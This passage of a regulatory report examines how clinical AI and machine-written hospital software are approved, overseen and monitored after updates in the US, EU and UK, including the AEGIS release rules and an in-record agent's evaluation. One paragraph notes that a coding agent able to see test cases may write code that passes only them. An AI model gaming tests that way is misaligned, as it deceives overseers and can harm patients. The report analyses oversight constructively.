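When reasonable care could not have prevented a fault, a negligence claim may fail against everybody, leaving the patient with nothing. Product liability exists partly for such cases, because the maker of a defective product can be liable without having been careless. But the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors in legal disputes, warned in June 2026 that British law doesn't clearly treat AI systems as products. Their suppliers are therefore likely to escape this strict liability, which leaves patients to claim against clinicians or the NHS. It is even harder to find a maker to sue over in-house software, because the hospital built the rule but never sold it, and the company behind the coding agent supplied a general-purpose tool.

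People who want clearer responsibility disagree about who should hold it. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi want a named owner for every tool, while Abulibdeh and colleagues want liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy AI. In *The Clinical Safety Officer*, the consultancy Safehand argues that under the English standards an organisation's top management is always accountable and the safety officer is not personally accountable. A court or a professional regulator could interpret the standards differently.

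These positions are easier to reconcile if a named person answers for having done a particular check properly, while the institution compensates patients for harm from any faults that get through. If owners had to pay for faults they could not find, sensible people would refuse the role. The hospital would also have to write down what each signature covers. The pharmacist would sign that the limit and the exceptions match the guideline, and the dialysis nurse would sign that the codes include every kind of dialysis the unit provides. If a patient came to harm, investigators could then see which check had failed, or that the hospital had never asked anyone to do the check that was needed.

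## What the law requires before release

Some software needs a regulator's permission before anyone uses it on patients, regardless of the checks a hospital records for itself. In the United States, whether software needs permission depends partly on whether a clinician can review the reasons for its recommendations. The European Union has no exemption for software whose reasons can be reviewed, but it is more lenient with software a hospital builds for itself than with software a company sells. The British government has just accepted a plan to rewrite its rules.

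### The four American criteria

Software can be a medical device in American law if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Companies need the FDA's clearance or approval to sell most devices that carry more than minimal risk. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress removed some decision support from the definition of a device. The exemption covers software that meets all four of these criteria:

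1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients does not qualify.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient.

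The statute adds little to these phrases, so much depends on how the FDA interprets them in its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the agency revised the guidance on 6 January to replace a 2022 version. The earlier version had drawn criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA reissued the new guidance on 29 January with a small correction, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes the corrected text. The guidance isn't binding, and makers may meet the criteria in other ways, but they can use it to predict when the FDA will act.

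The potassium rule would probably pass the first two criteria. The FDA lists a potassium result in a patient's record as an example of medical information, although software that calculates the potassium level from the laboratory analyser's signal is a device. The third criterion is harder to meet because the rule makes one suggestion instead of offering a list. In the FDA's view, software that gives a specific treatment directive fails this criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the requirements for devices. The FDA also considers an alert exempt if it flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, and meets the fourth criterion. An alarm that detects sepsis is a device.

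A decision not to enforce is weaker than an exemption because the software is still legally a device, and the FDA can change its enforcement policy much more easily than Congress can change the statute.

### What the clinician must be shown

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker explain, in the software or its labelling, what the product is for, who should use it and on which patients. The maker should also list the inputs and their required quality, and describe in plain language how the algorithm was developed and validated, including the general approach (with the logic or methods where appropriate), the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the output should show relevant facts and gaps, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

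Software can qualify as a non-device even if the company keeps its source code secret. Publishing the code may not be enough to qualify if doctors get no explanation they can follow. The FDA also accepts machine learning as a possible basis for recommendations, so a model with unreadable weights isn't automatically a device.

As the coding agent wrote it, the potassium rule displays only the words "potassium replacement". To follow the FDA's recommendations, it would have to display something like "Potassium 3.1 mmol/L, measured 11 days ago. No dialysis recorded." A doctor could see at once that the result was old. A doctor who knew that the patient had peritoneal dialysis at home could also see that the software had no record of it. For a patient who had never been tested, the display would have to show that there was no result, which would expose the fault that turns a missing value into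 zero. A good display can give the doctor a chance to catch errors that a reviewer missed in the code.

This protection works only when the software makes a recommendation. When the amiodarone alert in Boston failed to appear, doctors had nothing on the screen to review. The FDA's definition of automation bias covers this kind of error, but a plain-language explanation attached to each recommendation cannot prevent it.

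### Chronic and acute back pain

In one of the FDA's examples, software recommends a single care pathway for each patient with chronic low back pain, such as conservative management or referral to a spine surgeon. It uses the patient's history, duration of symptoms and documented clinical findings, and a professional reviews the recommendation before acting on it. This is one of the cases in which the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements.

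The FDA will regulate the software as a device if it recommends pathways for acute back pain after an injury, or for other emergencies that may need immediate treatment. Its code could be almost identical to that of a version for non-urgent cases, and just as easy to read. But a newly injured patient may have an unstable fracture, and the doctor may not have time to question the recommendation. The agency considers independent review unlikely when a decision is urgent, and notes that automation bias increases under time pressure.

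The FDA has moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. According to the National Law Review's analysis of the 6 January version, the agency removed most of the language under which time-critical software automatically failed the third criterion, but left it in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. It also added urgency to its discussion of the fourth criterion. The correction of 29 January deleted a leftover reference. The change makes sense because a shortage of time affects whether a doctor can review a recommendation, not whether the software has made one.

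A small code edit can have legal consequences for a hospital. Suppose the chronic pathway in the example applies only to patients who have had pain for more than 12 weeks, and a coding agent drops this condition while tidying up the code. The pathway now accepts patients who were injured this morning. If the hospital then offers the software for these patients, the FDA intends to regulate it, although the change request may have described only a tidier layout. Running a test patient with a fresh injury, whom the software should reject, would catch the mistake.

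A wrong estimate could be fatal even when the decision is not urgent. The FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, because doctors have time to weigh the estimate when they plan the operation. It will regulate software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate care. This approach is reasonable if doctors with enough time notice bad recommendations, but the guidance does not require makers to show that they do.

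### Does the test measure understanding?

The fourth criterion mostly tests disclosure. Under the statute, it depends on what the software is intended to enable, and the FDA's recommendations cover the information that accompanies the software. The agency says developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but it sets no minimum for how many clinicians must understand the explanation or notice a wrong recommendation.

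In two of the FDA's examples, software counts as a device because users lack information about the basis for its recommendations. The first product suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. Doctors have enough time and training to review it, but the maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, the independence of the validation data or the variables that most influenced each recommendation. The second ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies, but users cannot get the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient. The FDA does not mention any doctor misunderstanding either product. Presumably both could avoid being classed as devices if their makers supplied the missing information, even if nobody read it.

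Disclosure is a practical legal test because a regulator can check whether a list of inputs exists, while measuring users' understanding would require an experiment for each product and perhaps for each kind of user. The FDA also warns against information overload and asks makers to put the most relevant information first. Hospitals can use the disclosed information in their own tests. If the maker states that the validation data included no dialysis patients, for example, the hospital knows to test the software on them.

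The apartment-price experiments suggested that people don't necessarily catch more mistakes when they can see how a model works, so it is risky to assume that an explanation leads to independent judgement.

A maker could test whether the full explanation helps doctors spot errors by giving two groups of doctors the same 20 recommendations, four of them deliberately wrong, and giving only one group the explanation. If both groups caught the same number of errors, the explanation would not have helped. Such a test would cost far less than a clinical trial and would measure something closer to behavioural understanding, although only for the cases in the test.

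The reviewer in the statute is the professional who treats an individual patient. The statute does not address whether the person who releases the software to a whole hospital understands it. That person is not looking at a particular patient, so a message such as "No dialysis recorded" does not help them. They need to know which codes the software searches for.

### Software that a hospital builds for itself

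A hospital that generates its own rule has no vendor to supply labelling or apply for clearance. If the rule meets all four American criteria, it isn't a device, whoever wrote it. The hospital judges this itself and doesn't need the FDA to confirm it.

The law is less clear on in-house software that fails the criteria, such as a sepsis alarm. The American definition of a device depends on its intended use, with no general exemption for software that a hospital does not sell. A narrower exemption means that licensed practitioners who make devices solely for their own practice do not have to register with the FDA as manufacturers. In a separate policy on medical apps, the agency applies the same idea to a doctor who creates an app and lets colleagues in a group practice use it. The doctor could lose this protection by promoting the app to other practitioners.

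A hospital with 2,000 doctors does not obviously count as a practitioner's own practice, and the FDA's January guidance does not address hospital-built software. Hospitals have had little practical reason to find out where the limit lies, because the agency has concentrated on companies that distribute products. Machine-written code may give them a reason to. Few hospitals tried to build a sepsis alarm when it took a team of analysts a year, but a clinician with a coding agent may now have a prototype within days.

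The EU has written rules for this situation. Its Medical Device Regulation covers software intended for diagnosis or treatment, and has no exemption for recommendations that a doctor can review. Software that informs such decisions normally belongs in class IIa or higher, which means that an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before a company can sell it. Under Article 5(5), a hospital can avoid that assessment, and most of the regulation's other requirements, for a device that it makes and uses only within its own institution. The main conditions are:

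- The hospital does not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It works under an appropriate quality management system.
- It justifies in writing why no equivalent product on the market can meet the specific needs of its patients at the appropriate level of performance.
- It documents the design, the manufacturing process and the performance data in enough detail for the national authority to check them.
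- It publishes a declaration that identifies the device and states whether it meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, with reasons for any that it does not fully meet.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems.

The general safety requirements still apply. For software they include risk management and verification according to the state of the art, so a German hospital cannot rely on Article 5(5) if it has only generated the potassium rule and tried it on two patients. However, nobody outside the hospital has to approve the rule before its first use. The authority can ask for information, inspect the hospital's work and restrict certain types of in-house device, but it might not learn of a device until something has gone wrong.

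A coding agent makes it cheap to build a replacement for something a hospital could buy, but saving money is not a permitted reason under the condition about equivalent products. If the hospital in Aachen wanted to use its pneumothorax model on patients under this exemption, it would have to explain why the commercial pneumothorax detectors already on sale did not meet its patients' needs. It might have a good case if those detectors rely on chest drains, but it would need evidence.

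The ban on transfers limits the most promising way to help small hospitals, which is to share the work. A large hospital can publish its test patients and explain what went wrong with its first version, but it loses the exemption if it gives the finished rule to a separate hospital. The ban has a purpose, since a rule that works with one hospital's dialysis codes may fail with another's, and the receiving hospital may not know how to check. But a small hospital that generates its own rule from scratch could end up with a worse one than its neighbour was barred from sharing.

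It is also not always clear whether a hospital has made a device. Many record systems have a built-in tool that lets customers create alerts. A hospital that enters a new condition for an alert may think it is configuring a product, while a regulator may think it has made a new device with its own medical purpose. Hospitals would do well to settle the question before clinicians start using an agent to enter these conditions.

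### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and notice unexpected behaviour
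- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 covers the deployer, here the hospital using the system. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and, if it controls the input data, ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. If the hospital has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

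These articles come closer to behavioural understanding than the American criterion does, because they expect overseers to understand the system's limitations, beyond having access to an explanation, and to have the authority to stop it. They do not mention time, but a hospital that gives a nurse 300 outputs an hour to oversee would struggle to argue that it had provided the necessary support. Like the American criterion, however, Article 14 is about people who oversee a running system. A hospital could appoint competent overseers on every ward without anyone having examined the version they were overseeing.

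The duties do not yet apply to medical devices because the Digital Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. It sets fixed dates for the duties to start, whereas the European Commission originally wanted the delay to depend on when supporting measures such as standards were ready. The law firm describes the changes between the political agreement in May and the final text as mainly technical.

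The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in products under EU safety legislation, including medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives this date for the whole category, and a table by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists medical devices explicitly and gives the earlier date as 2 August 2027. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which the Act lists by use, start on 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the delay as 12 months for products and 16 months for listed uses. The listed uses include triaging emergency patients, so an AI tool that ranks people in an emergency department may have to comply eight months before one that reads their X-rays.

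From August 2028, makers of high-risk medical AI will have to satisfy both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act, because the final Omnibus regulation amends the separate law on machinery but not the one on medical devices. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*, which was based on a summary of the provisional deal, reported that lawmakers treated medical devices differently from machinery. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists an expanded enforcement role for the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, among the changes now in force.

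A medical device is high-risk under the product route only if it needs an independent assessment, and a hospital's in-house device under Article 5(5) does not need one. On that reading, a hospital could build its own AI model and avoid Articles 14 and 26, including their specific duties on oversight, unless the model falls under a listed use such as emergency triage. The general safety requirements for devices would still apply.

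The other gap comes from the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires the system to infer from its input how to produce an output. The potassium rule compares a number with 3.5, so it does not seem to infer anything in this sense, even though an AI model wrote it. According to the Act's introductory text, systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons" should not count as AI. A coding agent's rule was not defined solely by people, so a lawyer could argue that the Act covers it. The more natural reading is that the definition depends on how software works when it runs, and that a fixed rule is outside the Act whoever wrote it. The oversight duties would then not apply to much of the generated code in care pathways.

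### Model cards in American health records

Another US disclosure rule applies to companies that make health record systems. To qualify for certain federal incentives, a record system needs certification from a programme run by ASTP/ONC, the health department's technology office. Certified systems support care in more than 96 percent of American hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, so a condition of certification affects nearly all of them.

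The office finalised such a condition in its 2023 HTI-1 rule, and the condition took effect at the beginning of 2025. A company that supplies a predictive tool as part of a certified record must give users detailed information about it, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. This information, often called a model card, summarises how developers built, trained and validated the model. A hospital could use it to check, for example, whether a sepsis score had been validated on patients like its own.

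The rule covers tools that learn from data and are supplied by the record system's developer. A sepsis score from the developer needs a card, but the potassium rule does not, because it makes no prediction from training data. A model that a hospital builds does not need one either, although the record system must give users a place to enter the corresponding information. The hospital could still ask a clinician to fill in a card for each of its models, which would take little time and might reveal that nobody knew what to enter.

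In December 2025 ASTP/ONC proposed to remove the requirement. According to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the proposal, HTI-5, would delete 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One of the revisions would "fully remove" the model cards. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy. Healthcare Dive reported that officials described the criteria they wanted to cut as well established in the market, duplicated elsewhere or too burdensome for companies.

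The argument about utility is fair but not very strong. Nobody seems to have shown that model cards improve care, and companies spend money on them. But the rule had been in force for less than a year when the office proposed to remove it, which is hardly enough time to find an effect on patients. A card is also more likely to help the committee that selects a tool than a doctor at the bedside, so a study of doctors' decisions could easily miss its value.

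If the requirement is removed, some disclosure will remain. A maker that wants its software to stay outside device regulation still has a reason to provide the information the FDA recommends for the fourth criterion, and some of that information would also appear in a model card. Large hospitals can ask for a card in their contracts, but small hospitals have less power to insist and are less able to run their own validation studies if the vendor refuses.

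In August 2026 the office still listed HTI-5 as a proposed rule. The existing requirement stands until a final rule takes effect. *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification*, from the certification body Drummond Group, advises developers not to remove what they have built. Hospitals that rely on model cards should check the rule's status before they sign or renew a contract.

### Britain's National Commission

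Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, including software. Makers of the lowest-risk devices, class I, can declare that their own product complies and then register it. Many AI products have reached the market this way. In Great Britain the device rules apply mainly to products placed on the market, so they largely exclude software that a hospital makes and uses only on its own patients. In England, the NHS clinical safety standards cover some of that gap.

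In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, chaired by the hospital consultant Alastair Denniston. After gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people, the commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026 in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (MHRA, 2026). HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that 73 percent of respondents to the published research did not think the current framework was enough to ensure safety and performance standards. *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, by the technology trade body techUK, reports that two thirds of industry respondents thought the framework restricted innovation. Both groups may be right, because rules designed for products that rarely change can delay a useful update and also miss a harmful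 one.

The commission wants the MHRA to authorise new AI models in stages. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) says a new model would first work under close supervision and tight limits, then receive fuller authorisation after showing that it was safe in real use. Utah's prescription pilots follow the same idea, and the dispute over how to count Doctronic's agreement with its physicians suggests that the MHRA will have to define success carefully.

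Other recommendations would change who has to be involved. The commission found that regulators know little about the risks and benefits of many self-declared class I products, and that some may need more oversight before use. It also wants clearer rules on when low-risk decision support is not a medical device. The potassium rule might then not count as a device, but a wrong suggestion of potassium can be fatal, so "low-risk" would need a careful definition. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* notes that the commission also recommends agreed plans for managing changes to a device.

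Manufacturers and healthcare providers would share responsibility. Their contracts would specify which party provides each risk control, so that frontline staff are not left with duties they have no means of carrying out. Providers would train their staff and assess whether they are ready to use a product. This arrangement works less well for in-house software, where the same hospital is both manufacturer and provider and there is no contract to divide the work.

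Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) says manufacturers may have to improve transparency by providing model cards and labels that change with the product. British regulators could introduce model cards while American officials are trying to abolish them. The public would be able to look up a particular device's safety information, including adverse incidents.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), but this did not change the law. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) lists ten priorities for the next year and says much of the detail is still to come. The chief executive of the Health Foundation, a charity that supplied research to the commission, thinks the real test will be whether the NHS has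 the capacity and skills to put AI into use and monitor it safely.

### Who reviews and who approves

The table compares the regimes as of December 2026, with planned changes marked.

| Regime | Who must be able to review | What they must be shown | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: exempt decision support | The clinician who uses it | Purpose, inputs, approach, data and validation in plain language; gaps in the patient's data | No regulator; the maker judges whether it qualifies |
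| US: device software that needs clearance or approval | FDA reviewers | The maker's technical documentation and test evidence | The FDA |
| US: predictive tools supplied with certified records (removal proposed) | Users of the record system | A model card | Nobody approves the tool; a certification body certifies the record system |
| EU: commercial decision support | The notified body; from August 2028, also the people who oversee high-risk AI | Technical documentation; later, what overseers need to understand limits and interpret output | The notified body, for class IIa and above |
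| EU: in-house devices | The national authority, if it asks | Justification, design and performance data; a public declaration | The hospital |
| Great Britain: class I software | In England, the clinical safety officers of the maker and the deploying organisation | The hazard log and safety case | The maker declares compliance; the deploying organisation decides on use |
| Great Britain: commission's plan | The MHRA and healthcare providers; the public can look up safety information | Evidence from supervised use and regular performance reports | The MHRA, in stages |

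A hospital still has to check that a product fits its own data before switching it on, because approval by the FDA or a notified body does not establish this.

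## Approving updates and monitoring software in use

An approval covers one version of the software, used with the hospital's data and patients at the time, and all of these can change. A coding agent may rewrite a rule, or a supplier may replace the language model in a product. The record system may give a drug a new code, which is how the amiodarone alert in Boston began to fail. If the hospital takes over a neighbouring dialysis unit, it will have many more patients for whom the potassium rule could go wrong. The approving committee is likely to receive requests only for deliberate edits.

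Researchers call gradual changes like these "drift". The patients or their measurements may change, for example when a ward starts to admit older people. The same measurements may also come to mean something different, as when a new treatment makes a once dangerous result harmless.

Most AI medical devices do not learn from new data after approval, as Farhad Abtahi of the Karolinska Institute in Sweden told the Greek news site Newsbeast. Keeping a model fixed prevents unexamined updates but not drift. According to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (2025), the FDA says that tests on past data give a useful baseline but are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions.

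### The parts of a predetermined change control plan

An American maker generally has to apply to the FDA again before it releases a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan can spare it some of these applications. In the plan, the maker and the FDA agree in advance which changes the maker may release and how it must test each one. The FDA finalised its guidance for devices that contain AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Both versions call for a plan with the same three parts.

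Suppose a company sells a sepsis alarm and wants to retrain it every six months. Its description of modifications lists the changes it plans to make, such as retraining on new adult patients with the same inputs. The FDA recommends that the company list a limited number of specific changes, each of which it can test. The company also has to state whether a person or the software will put each change into effect.

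The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, with pass marks fixed in advance. For example, the company might promise that every new version will detect at least 75 percent of sepsis cases. The test patients should be separate from the training patients and should generally come from other hospitals. The company weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes in the impact assessment and explains how the tests will control those risks.

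The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. When the company retrains the alarm, it checks whether the change is on the list and whether it has followed the protocol. If so, it documents the change and releases the new version without another application. If the new version detects only 74 percent of cases, the company can't release it under the plan. Lowering the pass mark would change the plan, which generally requires another application. A company that departs from its plan may be breaking the law, and the FDA can ask a court to stop it or seize the product.

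The labelling should tell users that the device has such a plan and that updates may change how it performs. A hospital therefore learns about updates but has no formal say in them unless its contract gives it one. It still needs to test each new version on its own data, as it did the first.

### Substantial changes in Europe

The EU has no equivalent of the American plan, according to *AEGIS*, a Karolinska Institute paper (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026). The AI Act comes closest. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a high-risk system is substantially modified. For a system that continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

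It remains unclear when a change counts as a substantial modification. The Medical Device Regulation, which will continue to apply alongside the AI Act, has no equivalent to the Act's arrangement for changes agreed in advance. A planned update could therefore avoid reassessment under the AI Act but still need it under the Medical Device Regulation.

Britain's MHRA supports change control plans, but the law does not yet formally provide for them. In February 2026 the agency tried out the idea with regulators, clinicians and companies, and published the results as *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, which is not MHRA policy. Participants thought a plan should not cover a change to a device's intended purpose or an increase in its risk class. They also agreed that extending a tool from adults to children would probably be a significant change, though an agent could extend the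 potassium rule in this way by deleting a single age condition.

### Can a plan cover an agent that rewrites code?

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) treats the American plan as the central regulatory mechanism for every kind of adaptive system, from retrained models to agents that improve themselves. This is plausible for retraining, which can leave the code, inputs and purpose unchanged, so the company can repeat the same test each time. But an agent told to improve the sepsis alarm might add an input, reword the message, exclude some patients or edit a function that another alert also uses, and no company can list every such change in advance.

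A company could try to limit the results instead of the edits, for example by letting the agent rewrite anything as long as the software's output stays the same for 5,000 stored patients. This is easy to check, but even if all 5,000 results match, the output could still differ for about 6 in every 10,000 similar patients, and the company would learn little about patients unlike any in the set. An agent that can see the test cases may also write code that works only for them.

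A plan is more convincing if it gives the agent a narrow task. For example, it could allow the agent to add codes to the list of dialysis treatments if a dialysis nurse confirms each one and the rule's output changes only for patients who have one of the new codes. Rewriting the whole rule would need a fresh approval.

The FDA will consider plans under which software implements changes automatically, and suggests that makers set clear limits on such updates. Releases under such a plan would be a lawful form of autonomous deployment, but their safety would depend on how well people had chosen the limits.

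Products built on a large language model raise a further difficulty, because another company may control the model. Participants in the MHRA workshop thought a plan could probably cover small changes to a prompt, but usually not a switch to a different version of the model. The FDA asked for comments on such questions in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of August 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the options range from internal documentation by the maker to FDA authorisation before each change. Comments closed on 19 October, and the agency has stressed that the paper does not propose policy.

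Developers increasingly use language models as judges to decide which version of a product is best. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on change control plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. It cites a review of 49 healthcare studies that used language models as judges, 13 of which had no validation by human experts. It proposes that a judge may pick out a promising change, but independent clinical evidence should decide whether the change reaches patients. This seems right, especially if the judge and the coding agent come from the same model family and are likely to miss the same faults.

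### AEGIS: preset rules for each new version

A change control plan needs precise rules for deciding what happens to each new version. Afdideh and colleagues published AEGIS, a set of such rules for retrained models, in npj Digital Medicine on 13 October 2026. AEGIS tests every new version on a fixed set of patients that the developers never use for training. Separately, it tests the version already in use on the newest batch of patients. It can therefore approve the new version and raise an alarm about the old one at the same time.

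For a model that detects sepsis, the researchers used these rules, which AEGIS checks from the top:

| Result | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Reject | The new version detects fewer than 65 percent of sepsis cases |
| Refer for clinical review | It detects fewer than 66 percent, or over 1.5 percentage points fewer than the first approved version |
| Approve with conditions | Between 30 and 70 percent of the monitored measurements have shifted in the newest patients, so the release needs closer monitoring |
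| Approve | The new version has passed the checks above |
| Alarm, decided separately | The version in use does badly on the newest patients, or over 90 percent of the measurements have shifted |

The researchers ran 11 assessments on past records from intensive care. In the first six, all the patients came from one hospital, and AEGIS approved every version. For the other five, the researchers changed the data to provoke particular results:

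| Data added | Sepsis cases detected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patients from a second hospital | 80.9% | Approve with conditions |
| Ordinary patients, after data from the second hospital had entered the training set | 70.2% | Clinical review |
| 100 patients with grossly distorted values | 69.7% | Approve, with alarm |
| Ordinary patients | 82.4% | Approve |
| 25,000 patients with corrupted data | 42.8% | Reject, with alarm |

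AEGIS referred a version that detected 70.2 percent of cases for clinical review, then approved a worse one that detected 69.7 percent. Both were more than the permitted 1.5 points below the first approved version, which had detected 72.3 percent. Afdideh and colleagues explain that the full system sets aside the comparison with the first version in this situation, and that simpler rules would have sent the worse version to review as well. They also argue that an alarm about the old version is a reason to release its replacement sooner. That may be true in an emergency, but an emergency is also when a hospital would most want someone to look at the replacement.

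The 82.4 percent version would raise a false alarm for 14.4 percent of patients without sepsis, compared with 6.7 percent for the first version, an increase that ward staff would certainly notice. AEGIS approved it because it was compared with the first version only on missed cases, and the limit on false alarms was very loose.

Since the researchers had designed these five scenarios to trigger each result, they also tested whether AEGIS could detect a real difference between two hospitals. With batches of 100 patients, every batch from the second hospital had a higher drift score than every batch from the first, but AEGIS flagged none of them at the preset limit of 30 percent. It flagged 11 percent of batches of 200 and all batches of 500. An intensive care unit with 40 patients a month would need more than a year to collect 500.

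The drift score produced no false alarms in 100 batches from the original hospital, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. The score measures only whether the inputs have changed, so it cannot detect that the same blood result now means something different for the patient.

### Small losses that add up

The second application was a model that outlines brain tumours on scans. Its score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely its outline overlaps with the correct one. The researchers retrained it 12 times as scans from a different group of patients came in. AEGIS rejected the first two versions and approved the next five, two of them with an alarm. It rejected the last five because each scored below the best approved version, which scored 0.742.

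Here the new version had to match the last approved one with no allowance for a lower score. The researchers checked what would happen if they allowed a small loss. With a tolerance just above 0.019, AEGIS would have approved all of the last five versions:

| Version | Score | Change from the version before |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.742 | |
| 8 | 0.723 | −0.019 |
| 9 | 0.714 | −0.009 |
| 10 | 0.706 | −0.008 |
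| 11 | 0.707 | +0.001 |
| 12 | 0.698 | −0.009 |

Each step would have been within the tolerance, but the total loss would have been 0.044, more than twice the limit for a single update. Participants in the MHRA workshop had warned about such accumulation and wanted plans to state when a series of small updates needs reassessment. Comparing each version with a fixed reference as well as the previous version prevents losses from building up this way. This would also work for code if a committee compared the twentieth edit of a rule with the version it originally approved.

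### What people decide and what the rules decide

In AEGIS, people choose the limits, decide which of the four results are available and check the diagnoses in the data that the model learns from. AEGIS then determines the result for each version automatically. People must review any version that it refers for clinical review and investigate any alarm, but approval needs no further human judgement. AEGIS is meant to support the maker's decision, which remains subject to the usual regulation, but a company could connect it to the release system so that approved versions went live automatically.

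The people who set the limits therefore decide many releases without seeing any of them. Choosing a tolerance of 0.02 instead of 0.01 would have let through five worse tumour models. A hospital or company should document that choice as carefully as a sign-off, including the clinical reasons and the name of the person responsible. Afdideh and colleagues describe all their limits as illustrative. They have not used AEGIS on live patients or measured how much staff time it would take.

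### An agent inside a health record

Canvas Medical has repeatedly updated its agent Hyperscribe while clinics were using it. Hyperscribe listens to a consultation and turns it into structured entries in the patient's record, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company combined clinicians' comments, technical monitoring, cost tracking and controlled tests of each change. Several of the researchers work for the company.

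The tests used 823 stored cases, most of them real consultations. Twenty clinicians wrote criteria for what a good note on each case should contain, and an AI agent used them to score notes from seven versions. These were controlled comparisons, not trials in which patients received different versions.

The median score rose from 84 to about 95 percent. The first three changes, which included new prompts and a different data format, made practically no difference. The improvement came when the company switched to newer language models. A model supplied by someone else therefore mattered more than months of work on the product, so a new model that is worse would be a serious risk. Even after the improvement, a quarter of the notes scored about 80 percent or less.

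Clinicians using the live software left 107 comments over three months. The share of comments reporting errors fell from 79 percent in September 2025 to 30 percent in December, while the share that were positive rose from 14 to 45 percent. In one early case, the software recorded the psychiatric problems of a patient's father as the patient's own. Engineers traced this kind of error to vague instructions at one stage of the process and rewrote them. The company also changed its speech-recognition supplier. Complaints about such mix-ups then fell to two.

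The shift in comments is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and early users may be unusually keen to help. December's percentages could have come from just 20 comments. Counting comments also gives a complaint about a short treatment plan the same weight as a dangerous error. One of the problems under investigation was that one patient's data had appeared in another's record, for unknown reasons.

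The technical monitoring found that 6.6 percent of attempts to write a note ran into an error, and that automatic retries brought the completion rate to 99.6 percent. A completed note can still be wrong, so the completion rate does not measure medical accuracy.

The tests cost about $25,000 in computing and took 919 hours of clinicians' time. Most of that time went into criteria that the company can reuse, and testing another version costs about $3,600. A hospital could do the same for its own rules on a much smaller scale by keeping the test patients from the first approval and running every later version on them.

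### The agent that looks for immune side effects

Some cancer drugs work by stimulating the immune system, which may then attack healthy organs. A team at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, built an AI agent that searches clinical notes for signs of this. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues, 2025) is a field guide for other hospitals, based on the project and on interviews with 20 clinicians, engineers and managers.

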